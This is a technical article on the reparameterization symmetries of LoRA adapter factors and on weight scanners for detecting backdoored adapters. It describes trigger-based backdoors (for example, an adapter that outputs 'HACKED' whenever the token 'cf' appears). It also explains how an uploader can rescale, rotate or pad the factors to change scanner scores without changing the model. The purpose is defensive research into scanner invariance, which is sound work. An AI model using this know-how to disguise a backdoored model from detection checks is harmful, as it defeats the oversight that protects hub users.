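# Factorization symmetries of LoRA adapters and scanners that are invariant to them

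## LoRA adapters and what a weight scanner reads

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning a large neural network. A developer keeps the network's original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. The file containing these numbers is called an adapter. People share adapters on public websites, and an adapter can hide malicious behaviour, so researchers have built weight scanners, programs that label an adapter benign or malicious from its numbers alone. LoRA stores each change to the network as two thin matrices whose product is the change. Infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product, which complicates scanning because two adapter files can differ in every number and still give the same model. A transformation that changes the matrices but not their product is called a symmetry. A scanner is invariant to the symmetry if it gives the original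 and transformed files the same score.

### How LoRA changes a model

Most of the weights of a language model sit in matrices. A weight matrix W₀ with d_out rows and d_in columns takes a vector x of d_in numbers and returns W₀x, a vector of d_out numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W₀ and train a correction beside it:

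h = W₀x + sBAx

Here B is a d_out×r matrix, A is an r×d_in matrix, and s is a fixed number. The inner dimension r, the rank of the adapter, is much smaller than d_out or d_in. A maps x to r numbers, B maps those to d_out numbers, and s scales the result. The layer adds this to W₀x and passes the sum to the rest of the network. The matrix ΔW = sBA is the update, and B and A are its factors. Training begins with random entries in A and zeros in B, so the update is initially zero and the adapted model is identical to the base model. After training, a user can merge the adapter by adding ΔW to W₀, or keep it separate and swap it for another.

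The two factors together have r(d_out + d_in) entries, compared with d_out × d_in for a full update. For a 4096×4096 matrix and r = 8, that is 65,536 entries instead of 16,777,216, or 256 times fewer. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the file for one fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 350GB to 35MB.

Hu and colleagues found by experiment that such a small r works. They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", and tested this by varying r. On WikiSQL, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, adapters on two kinds of attention matrix reached 73.4% accuracy at r = 1 and 73.5% at r = 64. With adapters on only one kind, accuracy rose from 68.8% at r = 1 to 70.5% at r = 4 and then stopped rising. They also compared the directions learned by a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter. Only the leading direction overlapped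 strongly, and they suspected that the others held mostly noise from training. If so, a file with a nominal rank of 64 can contain far fewer than 64 dimensions of learned behaviour, and a scanner measures the noise along with that behaviour.

Hu and colleagues did not expect small ranks to suffice for every task, and gave the example of a task in a different language from the original training. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested ranks from 1 to 512 and found that low-rank adapters learn as fast as full fine-tuning until the training data exceed their capacity, then learn more slowly. In reinforcement learning, where each training episode carries much less information, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

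The scale is s = α/r, where α is a constant that the developer sets. Thinking Machines used α = 32, a common choice, which makes s equal to 4 at r = 8 and 0.5 at r = 64. The product BA is a sum of r terms, each of them one column of B times one row of A. At the first training step, every term changes by the same amount on average, so a higher rank would mean a larger first step if the sum were not divided by r. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so roughly the same learning rate suits every rank. Hu and colleagues write that, with the Adam optimizer, tuning α is about the same as tuning the learning rate, so they fixed α instead of tuning it.

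A scanner that reads only an adapter's weights file cannot determine the scale, because the settings that determine it are stored separately. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the specification for the most familiar adapter library, puts each module's matrices in the weights file as lora_A.weight and lora_B.weight, and settings such as r and α in a second file, adapter_config.json. If two adapters have identical factors but one has α = 16 and the other has α = 32, their updates differ by a factor of two. The scale also depends on a flag called use_rslora, which turns on a variant of LoRA that divides α by √r instead of r.

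An adapter usually consists of many such pairs. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. The attention block has four matrices that can carry adapters: the query, key, value and output projections (q, k, v and o). In many current models, the MLP block has three more: the gate, up and down projections. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, mostly q and v. *Method comparison*, a note on the PEFT library's own experiments, still lists q and v as the default.

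Practice has since become more varied. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the MLP matrices learned better than adapters on attention, and that parameter count did not explain the gap. Rank 128 on the MLP beat rank 256 on attention, with about a quarter of a billion trained parameters in each case. So a scanner cannot assume one fixed set of modules. The number of updates also varies. A model with 32 layers has 64 updates if the adapters are on q and v, and 224 if they are on all seven projections, where some updates are square and others are not.

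### Backdoored adapters and why hubs screen for them

A backdoored adapter behaves normally unless the input contains a hidden trigger, which makes the model give an output chosen by the attacker (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024, *PEFTGuard*). *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". The attacker creates the backdoor by putting triggered examples in the fine-tuning data, where they made up 5% of the data in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Triggers can be much harder to spot than a stray token. Some of Sun and colleagues' adapters respond to a particular sentence structure, and others to text in a biblical style.

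Adapters suit attackers because training one takes only a consumer-grade graphics card, the base model stays untouched, and victims install the adapter themselves. The files are also small and easy to share. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* shows a 6.3MB adapter for a 350-million-parameter model. Hugging Face runs the main public hub for models, and Sun and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 adapters there by January 2024. The hub has grown a great deal since. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had more than 2 million public models of all kinds in 2025, and that users were increasingly making adapters and other derivatives of existing models. None of these figures measures how many adapters carry a backdoor.

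Testing an adapter by running it requires the base model, test inputs and, above all, the luck to include the trigger in those inputs. An adapter that misbehaves only on "cf" passes any test that leaves out "cf". Inspecting the training data would avoid this problem, but hubs rarely have the data. A weight scanner needs only the uploaded file. Sun and colleagues assume a defender who doesn't know the trigger, the training set or the intended task. A scanner for that defender can in principle check a whole hub before anyone runs any of its adapters.

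The drawback is that the scanner has to be trained to recognize a backdoor in weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for instance, trained 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for every base model they covered. A pattern learned from such a collection may not carry over to adapters in the wild. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random, 40 for each of two families of base model, and checked whether each would work with the model it was supposed to fit. Six did. Of those that loaded, 66% targeted a different base model from the one specified, and a further 18% had updates of almost no size. The audit did not look for backdoors, and many of the mismatched adapters presumably work on the model they were meant for, but a scanner tuned to one base model would encounter the same mix of adapters.

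### The mathematical tools

For example, if r = 1, s = 1, B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (4, 3), then the update BA has the rows (12, 9) and (16, 12).

- The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent. Here the lower row is 4/3 times the upper one, so the rank is 1. The rank of BA can never exceed r, but it can fall short of r, for example when two columns of B are equal.
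- The Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖_F, measures the overall size of a matrix: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For this update it is √(144 + 81 + 256 + 144) = 25.
- An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I. It rotates or reflects vectors and leaves their lengths alone. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which turns the plane by 90 degrees, is an example.
- The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is diagonal. The entries of Σ, the singular values, are never negative and run from largest to smallest. Here the update is 25 times the column (0.6, 0.8) times the row (0.8, 0.6), so its one nonzero singular value is 25. The squared Frobenius norm always equals the sum of the squared singular values.
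- The QR factorization writes a tall matrix as QR, where Q has perpendicular unit columns and R is a small, square, upper-triangular matrix. For B, Q is the column (0.6, 0.8) and R is the number 5.

QR is useful because it avoids forming the large matrix BA. If B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A are the QR factorizations, then BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ. The core matrix, R_B R_Aᵀ, is only r×r and has the same nonzero singular values as BA. In the example, it is the single number 5 × 5 = 25, which agrees with the SVD.

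Logistic regression turns a list of measurements into a score between 0 and 1. It multiplies each measurement by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and returns 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the only measurement were the Frobenius norm, with a weight of 0.2 and a constant of −4, the adapter above would have z = 1 and a score of about 0.73.

For such scores, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Suppose two backdoored adapters score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The backdoored adapter scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. AUROC measures only the ranking, not where to set the threshold for an alarm. The threshold matters a lot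 on a hub, because one that wrongly flags 1% of benign adapters produces 100 false alarms for every 10,000 benign uploads.

### Factors or product

The file holds B and A, but the adapter affects the model's behaviour only through the product sBA. In the earlier tiny adapter, doubling B to (6, 8) and halving A to (2, 1.5) leaves the rows of BA at (12, 9) and (16, 12), so the model gives the same output for every input. But the norm of B rises from 5 to 10, and the norm of A falls from 5 to 2.5. A scanner that flags any adapter with ‖B‖_F above 7 would pass the original file and flag the altered one.

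Doubling one factor and halving the other is the simplest case. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim et al., 2024) points out that any invertible r×r matrix M gives a new pair, BM and M⁻¹A, with the same product. The paper argues that almost any program that predicts something about a model from its adapter should therefore give the same answer for every such pair. The argument is stronger for a security tool, because the person who uploads the file chooses the pair and can switch to another without retraining.

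Measuring the product removes the problem but requires processing much more data. For Llama-2-7B with adapters on q and v, Sun and colleagues feed their classifier 64 matrices of 4096×4096, a little over a billion numbers per adapter. At rank 8, the factors of the same adapter hold about 4.2 million. Some quantities that depend only on the product are easy to compute from these smaller matrices. In the altered pair, for example, QR gives R = 10 for B and R = 2.5 for Aᵀ, so the core matrix, which is the product of the two, is again 25.

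## The freedom in the factors, stated exactly

Replacing B by BM and A by M⁻¹A, for any invertible r×r matrix M, preserves the product because M and its inverse cancel in the middle:

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = B(MM⁻¹)A = BA

The scale s multiplies the product BA, so the update sBA stays the same too. This replacement is a reparameterization of the adapter. Some papers call it a gauge transformation, a term from physics.

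The following case is small enough to check by hand. Let s = 1, let B have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let A be the 2×2 identity matrix. Let M have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The new factors are:

```
BM  =  | 2   2 |        M⁻¹A  =  | 1  −1 |
       | 0   1 |                 | 0   1 |
```

The first row of the product of the new B and the new A is (2·1 + 2·0, 2·(−1) + 2·1) = (2, 0), and the second row is (0, 1), so the product is still BA. For an input (x₁, x₂), the original A passes x₁ and x₂ to B, which doubles x₁. The new A passes on x₁ − x₂ and x₂, and the first output of the new B is 2(x₁ − x₂) + 2x₂ = 2x₁. The values passed from A to B are different, but the final output is the same.

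The invertible r×r matrices form a group, written GL(r). Reparameterizing by M and then by N has the same effect as reparameterizing once by MN, and reparameterizing by M⁻¹ reverses reparameterizing by M. The orbit of a pair (B, A) is the set of all pairs obtained by reparameterizing it with a matrix in GL(r). Since every reparameterization is reversible, two orbits are either identical or disjoint. Each module of an adapter has its own M, so an adapter with 64 modules allows 64 independent choices of M.

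Mathematicians knew this symmetry long before LoRA. *Fixed-rank matrix factorizations and Riemannian low-rank optimization* (2012) treats each orbit as a single point in the optimizer's search space. LoRA researchers first had to account for the symmetry when comparing adapters. To compare trained B matrices, *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) required a similarity measure that treats B and BC as identical for any invertible C.

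### Why full-rank factors have no other freedom

A reparameterization never changes the product. Conversely, if two pairs have the same product, does some M always connect them? Putterman and colleagues prove that it does when every factor has full rank, which means rank r. Suppose that BA = B′A′ and that all four matrices have rank r. The r×r matrices BᵀB and A′A′ᵀ are then invertible, and the proof takes three steps:

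1. Multiply both sides on the right by A′ᵀ(A′A′ᵀ)⁻¹. This cancels A′ and leaves B′ = BM, where M = AA′ᵀ(A′A′ᵀ)⁻¹.
2. The rank of BM cannot exceed the rank of M. Since BM = B′ has rank r, M also has rank r and is invertible.
3. Put BM in place of B′ to get BA = BMA′. Multiplying on the left by (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ cancels B, so A = MA′, and therefore A′ = M⁻¹A.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, adds that M is unique. If BM = BN, then multiplying on the left by (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ gives M = N. The same multiplication recovers M from two files, as M = (BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀB′. In the 2×2 example, it turns the new B, with rows (2, 2) and (0, 1), into M, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

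So for full-rank factors, each orbit is exactly the set of pairs with a given product. Therefore, as Kim notes, any quantity that stays the same under every M depends only on BA.

### Where the converse fails

A matrix of random entries has full rank with probability 1. But in LoRA, only A is initialized randomly. B starts at zero, so it does not have full rank when training begins.

Two training runs with different random seeds therefore start from the pairs (0, A₁) and (0, A₂), and both updates are zero. For one M to connect the pairs, every row of A₂ would have to be a linear combination of the rows of A₁. With r = 16 and d_in = 4096, each matrix has 16 random rows in a 4096-dimensional space, and two such sets almost never span the same subspace. So the pairs lie on different orbits, although the adapters do the same thing. While B is zero, all 65,536 entries of A can change without affecting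 the model.

This matters for a scanner because a measurement can be invariant to every M and still give different scores to two adapters with the same update. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that reparameterization does not change the projector onto the directions that a factor spans. For A, this projector is Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A. At the start of training it depends on the random seed, so a scanner that used it could give different scores to two adapters whose updates are both zero. The safe definition treats two modules as the same when their updates are equal, whether or not an M connects their factors.

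M is not unique here either. If B and A both have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 5 leaves both factors unchanged.

After training, most factors probably have full rank, if only because of noise. But a module that never received a training signal keeps B = 0, and a scanner for a public hub should be able to handle such modules. They may account for some of the near-empty adapters in the *Audit Before You Merge* survey.

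### How many numbers are redundant

To count the redundancy, take an M very close to the identity, M = I + εΩ, where ε is tiny and Ω is any r×r matrix. Its inverse is approximately I − εΩ. So B changes by εBΩ and A changes by −εΩA, and in the product these two changes cancel:

(εBΩ)A + B(−εΩA) = 0

Ω has r² entries, and for full-rank factors each different Ω moves the pair in a different direction. This makes r² of the r(d_out + d_in) numbers a module stores redundant, so the update has r(d_out + d_in − r) degrees of freedom.

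For d_out = d_in = 4096 and r = 16, the module stores 131,072 numbers, of which 256, or one in 512, are redundant. An adapter on the q and v projections of a 32-layer model of this width has 64 such modules, so 16,384 of its roughly 8.4 million numbers are redundant.

Despite these proportions, two files for the same adapter can be as far apart as the uploader wishes. The choice M = 1000I uses only one of the 256 degrees of freedom, yet it multiplies every entry of B, and therefore the norm of B, by 1000 and divides every entry of A by 1000. Both norms can be huge, but they cannot both be tiny, because the norm of B times the norm of A is never less than the norm of BA. In the 2×2 example, a diagonal M with entries 1000 and 0.001 turns B into diag(2000, 0.001) and A into diag(0.001, 1000), and the product is still diag(2, 1).

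### From one common scale to a general M

A scanner can be invariant to some choices of M and not to others, so the table lists the kinds of M in GL(r) from simplest to most general and applies one of each to the 2×2 example. In every row, the two factors multiply to diag(2, 1), apart from rounding to two decimals.

| Kind of M | Degrees of freedom at r = 16 | M used here | Rows of BM | Rows of M⁻¹A |
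|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common scale | 1 | 10 times the identity | (20, 0), (0, 10) | (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) |
| One scale per component | 16 | diag(0.5, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1) |
| Permutation | none, but 16! orderings | swap 1 and 2 | (0, 2), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Rotation | 120 | 45 degrees | (1.41, −1.41), (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) |
| General M | 256 | rows (1, 1), (0, 1) | (2, 2), (0, 1) | (1, −1), (0, 1) |

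**A single scale factor**, M = cI with c nonzero, multiplies B by c and divides A by c. A negative c also reverses every sign in the file. *LoRA-Muon* uses positive scales of this kind in its experiments, although its theory covers all of GL(r).

A diagonal M multiplies each column of B by its own number and divides the matching row of A by the same number, so their product, a component of BA, doesn't change. Even this mild change to the factors can change the results of software that reads them. Kim ranked the components of three trained adapters by the size of their gradients, a common way to decide which components to delete. After a diagonal M, typically only 5 of the original top 12 components were still in the top 12, although the adapters' predictions were the same.

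**Permutation.** M reorders the columns of B and the rows of A in the same way. This changes only the order of the components, and at r = 16 there are about 21 trillion possible orders. Putterman and colleagues distinguish this from the better-known symmetry of ordinary networks, where the neurons of a hidden layer can be reordered. An adapter generally lacks that symmetry, because reordering the rows of B would send its outputs to the wrong places in the frozen base model.

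Kim proves that, when BA has rank r, a reparameterization M preserves the components, up to their order, only if M is a diagonal matrix times a permutation. Any other M mixes them. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) concludes that "rank indices carry no intrinsic identity". A scanner that compares the third column of B across a thousand files is therefore comparing unrelated columns, unless training happened to put the components in a consistent order.

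**Rotation.** The orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect, form the subgroup O(r). The inverse of an orthogonal Q is its transpose, so the new pair is (BQ, QᵀA). Rotation preserves the Frobenius norms of B and A but can change every entry. In the table, it turns two sparse matrices into two with no zeros.

**General M.** The SVD factors any invertible M into the product of an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix and another orthogonal matrix. A general reparameterization is therefore a rotation, a separate scaling of each component and a second rotation. At r = 16, these have 120 + 16 + 120 = 256 degrees of freedom.

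Mixing also removes any upper limit on the size of a single component. In the original pair, the first component has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). With the M in the last line of the table, the first component has the rows (2, −2) and (0, 0), and the second has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 1). The top-right entries, −2 and 2, cancel in the sum. If M has the rows (1, t) and (0, 1), these entries become −2t and 2t, for any t. Kim proves that for r of at least 2, the norm of a chosen component can take any value at or above the smallest nonzero singular value of BA, which is 1 in the example.

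### Padding to a higher rank

No choice of M changes the shape of the factors, but another operation does. Add k columns of zeros to the right of B and any k rows, N, to the bottom of A:

[B 0][A; N] = BA + 0·N = BA

The file now has a nominal rank of r + k, but the product is unchanged. N can contain anything, including random noise or rows copied from a benign adapter. With k = 16 and d_in = 4096, the uploader can choose 65,536 numbers that have no effect on the model. The uploader must correct the scale, though, because s = α/r. For example, doubling the nominal rank would halve the update unless α also doubled.

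The zero columns of B are easy to find in the padded file, but the uploader can then reparameterize the factors with an invertible matrix of size r + k, which normally leaves no zero columns. The rank still reveals the padding, because the new left factor has r + k columns and a rank of at most r. Padded files are therefore among the rank-deficient cases above. Two copies of one adapter with different N generally lie on different orbits, and can be identified as the same adapter only by their updates.

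### What rounding allows

The algebra so far assumes exact numbers, but a file stores each number with a limited number of binary digits. Rounding changes a number within the format's normal range by at most a fraction u of its size, where u is about 0.00000006 in 32-bit floating point, 0.0005 in 16-bit floating point, and 0.004 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format with a wider range and fewer digits.

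Suppose that the uploader computes BM and M⁻¹A accurately and then rounds them, with errors E_B and E_A. The product of the stored factors is

(BM + E_B)(M⁻¹A + E_A) = BA + E_B(M⁻¹A) + (BM)E_A + E_B E_A

The other factor multiplies each rounding error, so small errors do damage when that factor is large. (More generally, Mandica, Brzozowski and colleagues (2026), in *GPart*, point out that changes of equal size to the factors can change the update by different amounts, depending on the current B and A.) The last term is negligible. The norm of the total error is then at most about

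2u · ‖B‖_F · ‖A‖_F · κ(M)

where κ(M), the condition number of M, is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It equals 1 for a common scale or a rotation and grows without limit as M comes closer to having no inverse.

A bad enough M can destroy the adapter. In the 2×2 example, let M have the rows (1, 3000) and (1, 3001), which gives it a condition number of about 18 million. The exact new factors are:

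```
BM  =  | 2  6000 |        M⁻¹A  =  | 3001  −3000 |
       | 1  3001 |                 |   −1      1 |
```

Their product is diag(2, 1), which is correct. But between 2048 and 4096, 16-bit floating point can store only even numbers, so both entries of 3001 become 3000. The product of the stored factors is then zero, so the adapter does nothing. A 32-bit file stores 3001 exactly and preserves the adapter.

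The worst-case bound is far too pessimistic for some matrices. With a diagonal M, the relative error of each component stays near 2u even when the condition number is enormous. Large errors arise when M mixes components to create large entries that must later cancel. Sign changes, permutations and scaling by powers of two cause no rounding as long as the numbers stay within range. This limit matters mainly in float16, which starts to lose precision below about 0.00006, so an entry of 0.01 can be divided by about 160 before it loses precision. In float32 and bfloat16, the same entry can shrink by more than 30 orders of magnitude.

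Kim tested reparameterizations on real models in 32-bit precision. Diagonal reparameterizations of six trained LoRA adapters changed no predictions, and the largest change in any output score was 0.00002. This is little evidence about mixing matrices, because diagonal matrices are the easy case. Kim also applied both diagonal and mixing matrices to low-rank factorizations of seven classifier layers. Again no predictions changed, and the output scores moved by less than 0.000001.

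An uploader who wants a file to look different doesn't need an extreme M. A random rotation changes practically every entry and adds about as much error as saving the original in the same format.

### Ordinary software that changes the factors

Unfamiliar factorizations are weak evidence of bad intent, since routine operations such as recompression by SVD also produce them. A program computes the SVD of the product, BA = UΣVᵀ, then stores UΣ as the new B and Vᵀ as the new A. If the adapter is full-rank and the program keeps every nonzero singular value, this only reparameterizes the adapter. Dropping some of those values to save space also changes the update.

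Changing the rank works in a similar way. Software that needs several adapters to have the same rank can pad the lower-rank ones with zeros. This padding is exact if the scale stays the same. Reducing the rank is exact only when the discarded singular values are zero.

Merging tools also write new factors. Hugging Face's *Model merging*, a guide to the PEFT library, shows a function that combines several adapters by a method the user chooses and saves the result as a new adapter. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* explains that one method, which prunes small values before merging, has a standard version that works on the factors and an SVD version that works on their product. Merging different adapters normally gives a new update, so the result is not a reparameterization of any of the originals. But an SVD method applied to a single adapter, with a weight of 1 and no reduction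 in rank, would return the same update in new factors.

The choice of method matters because the result of averaging factors depends on how each adapter is parameterized. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation of another adapter library, describes a default method that combines the B matrices and the A matrices separately, and an alternative that merges the updates using an SVD. Suppose a user averages two copies of the same adapter, one stored as (B, A) and the other as (−B, −A). The default method gives B = 0 and A = 0, so the merged adapter does nothing, whereas averaging the updates gives back the original adapter.

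## What statistics of the raw factors measure

Many simple measurements of an adapter file, such as the norm of B, depend on both the update and the pair of factors that stores it. The table shows which reparameterizations leave each of eight such measurements unchanged. The last two columns give the measurements for the 2×2 example, where B = diag(2, 1) and A is the identity, before and after applying the M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

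| Statistic | One common scale | One scale per component | Permutation | Rotation | General M | Before M | After M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of B | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| Norm of A | no | no | yes | yes | no | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Product of the norms | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 3.16 | 5.20 |
| Log-ratio, ln(‖B‖/‖A‖) | no | no | yes | yes | no | 0.458 | 0.549 |
| Singular values of B | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2, 1 | 2.92, 0.68 |
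| Mean entry of B | no | no | yes | no | no | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Kurtosis of B's entries | yes | no | yes | no | no | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Cosine similarity between columns of B | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 0 | 0.89 |

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the squared variance. It is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. This M happens to leave it unchanged, but a 45-degree rotation raises it to 2.19. The last row is an average over all pairs of columns, ignoring signs.

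This M changes the log-ratio only slightly, from 0.458 to 0.549. But a common scale of 10 makes the ratio 100 times larger, which adds ln 100 = 4.605 to the log-ratio. An uploader can give the log-ratio any value, since a common scale of e^(t/2) adds t to it. A common scale does not change the product of the norms, but other choices of M do.

No row has a "yes" under general M. If B has full rank, the matrices BM are exactly those whose columns span the same space as the columns of B. A number computed from B alone therefore stays the same under every M only if it is determined by that space.

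### What gradient flow conserves

These statistics can still be informative on ordinary adapters, because training produces factors that relate to the update in a regular way. The relation is exact in gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Suppose the loss depends on the factors only through BA, and let G be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the entries of BA. The chain rule gives the gradients GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A, so

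dB/dt = −GAᵀ and dA/dt = −BᵀG

The product rule then gives

d(BᵀB)/dt = −(BᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀB)

d(AAᵀ)/dt = −(BᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀB)

The right-hand sides are equal, so BᵀB − AAᵀ stays constant throughout training. This holds in every module, whatever the data and the rest of the network. LoRA starts with B = 0 and a random A₀, so at any later time

AAᵀ = A₀A₀ᵀ + BᵀB

Adding up the diagonal entries gives ‖A‖² = ‖A₀‖² + ‖B‖², so anyone with the final file can calculate ‖A₀‖, the norm of A before training. The 2×2 example cannot have come from such a run, because its B has a larger norm than its A. Halving B and doubling A leaves the update unchanged but gives a pair that could have come from one. So BᵀB − AAᵀ is constant during training but varies along an orbit.

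A symmetric r×r matrix has r(r+1)/2 independent entries, or 136 at r = 16. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, proved that gradient flow on a product of two matrices conserves only these entries and functions of them. An orbit at r = 16 has 256 dimensions, and the 120 beyond these 136 are rotations.

Noether's theorem derives a conserved quantity from each continuous symmetry of a physical system, but under gradient flow not every symmetry of the factors adds one. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) works through the case of 2×2 factors, which has four independent symmetries but only three conserved quantities, because rotation adds none. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) gives the reason. A symmetry M = I + εΩ yields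 a conserved quantity of this kind only if the direction in which it moves the factors is the gradient of some function. This is true when Ω is symmetric, but the Ω of a rotation is antisymmetric.

### Why B resembles the update

If the entries of A₀ are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, its rows are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. A₀A₀ᵀ is then close to δI, where δ is the squared length of a row. At d_in = 4096, its entries typically differ from those of δI by about 2% of δ. Putting AAᵀ = δI + BᵀB into the product gives

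(BA)(BA)ᵀ = δBBᵀ + (BBᵀ)²

So each singular value σ of B corresponds to a singular value σ√(δ + σ²) of BA. With δ = 1, for example, a singular value of 0.5 in B implies one of 0.56 in BA. If everyone used the same initialization and published their factors unchanged, a scanner could learn almost as much about the size of the update from B as from the product. But if an uploader multiplies B by 10 and divides A by 10, the singular value of B becomes 5 and the formula predicts 25.5 for BA, although the true value is still 0.56.

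The same equations explain why B changes much more than A. If ‖A₀‖ is 4 and ‖B‖ grows from 0 to 1, ‖A‖ grows only to √17, or about 4.12. *LoRA Done RITE* (Yen, Si and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in real training with conventional optimizers. One factor's norm changed substantially while the other's hardly changed, which the paper attributes to their unequal starting sizes.

The factors also play different roles at the start of training. The gradient of A is BᵀG, which is zero while B is zero, so the first step of gradient descent changes only B, and everything learned from the data at this stage is in B. With step size η, the resulting weight update is −ηGA₀ᵀA₀ (leaving out s), which is the full fine-tuning step −ηG restricted to the r random directions in A₀.

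This is probably why raw-factor statistics have had some success in scanners. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), for instance, the average log-ratio reached an AUROC of 0.867 on one base model and 0.658 on a larger one.

### What real optimizers change

Developers do not train with gradient flow, and each departure from it alters what the factors reveal.

**Weight decay** shrinks every weight at a rate λ, so BᵀB − AAᵀ decays as e^(−2λt). *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves more generally that every quantity gradient flow conserves with weight decay comes from one that is conserved without weight decay. The loss is flat along an orbit, so weight decay is the only restoring force there, as *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) points out for symmetries in general. Given enough time, weight decay would make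 BᵀB equal to AAᵀ, and the log-ratio would be 0 for every adapter. Fine-tuning is usually much too short for that. Lelle trained for 200 steps with a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.0002, so weight decay alone would shrink BᵀB − AAᵀ by about 0.04%.

**Finite steps** break the conservation law slightly. One gradient step of size η changes BᵀB − AAᵀ by

η²(AGᵀGAᵀ − BᵀGGᵀB)

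Halving the step size therefore cuts the error per step to a quarter. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) had already derived how finite steps and weight decay break such laws, and checked the equations on an image classifier. The error is no longer small when the learning rate is high enough to make the weights oscillate. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis studied the simplest case, where each factor is a single number. The oscillations pushed the two numbers towards equal size, but could die out before the sizes were equal.

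Adam, the usual optimizer for LoRA, divides each entry's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Marcotte and colleagues' 2025 paper analyses a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. They searched numerically and found no conserved quantity for a product of two matrices, except when both matrices are single numbers. The simplified Adam still limits how far each entry can move to the sum of the learning rates over the run, which is about 0.02 for Lelle's settings. A 4096×16 matrix B that starts at zero would then have a norm of at most 5.12. So the norm of B partly reflects the learning rate and the length of the run.

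Other optimizers conserve different quantities. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) proves that an optimizer that multiplies each entry's gradient by the entry itself conserves the sum of each column of B minus the sum of the matching row of A. Under that optimizer, the mean entry of B, which otherwise looks arbitrary, would carry information about training.

**Unequal learning rates** are the idea behind LoRA+, a method that trains B faster than A. With rates η_B and η_A, the conserved matrix becomes BᵀB/η_B − AAᵀ/η_A. Yen and colleagues tested LoRA+ with a rate for B four times that for A. Under gradient flow, this ratio gives

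AAᵀ = A₀A₀ᵀ + BᵀB/4

so A grows even less for a given B. The same model would result from training both factors at twice A's rate, starting from an A₀ that is √2 times larger. Only the factors would differ, by a common scale. A scanner that finds an unusual balance between the factors therefore cannot tell whether the developer changed the learning rates or the initialization. (LoRA+ in practice runs on Adam, where this equivalence is not exact.) Developers have reasons to change the initialization too. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, found that a smaller A₀ led to a lower final training error in matrix factorization and image classification.

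### Why ordinary variation is mostly rotation

Suppose two developers start from equivalent pairs, (B, A) and (BM, M⁻¹A), and train on the same data in the same order. The gradients for the second pair are GAᵀM⁻ᵀ and MᵀBᵀG, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. For the pairs to remain related by M after a step, B's gradient should have changed by a factor of M, not M⁻ᵀ. The two are equal exactly when M is orthogonal. For a rotation Q, one step gives

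BQ − ηGAᵀQ = (B − ηGAᵀ)Q

and A behaves in the same way. Plain gradient descent thus commutes with rotation: rotating the factors before training has the same effect as rotating them afterwards. Momentum and weight decay preserve this property, because they only add and rescale matrices.

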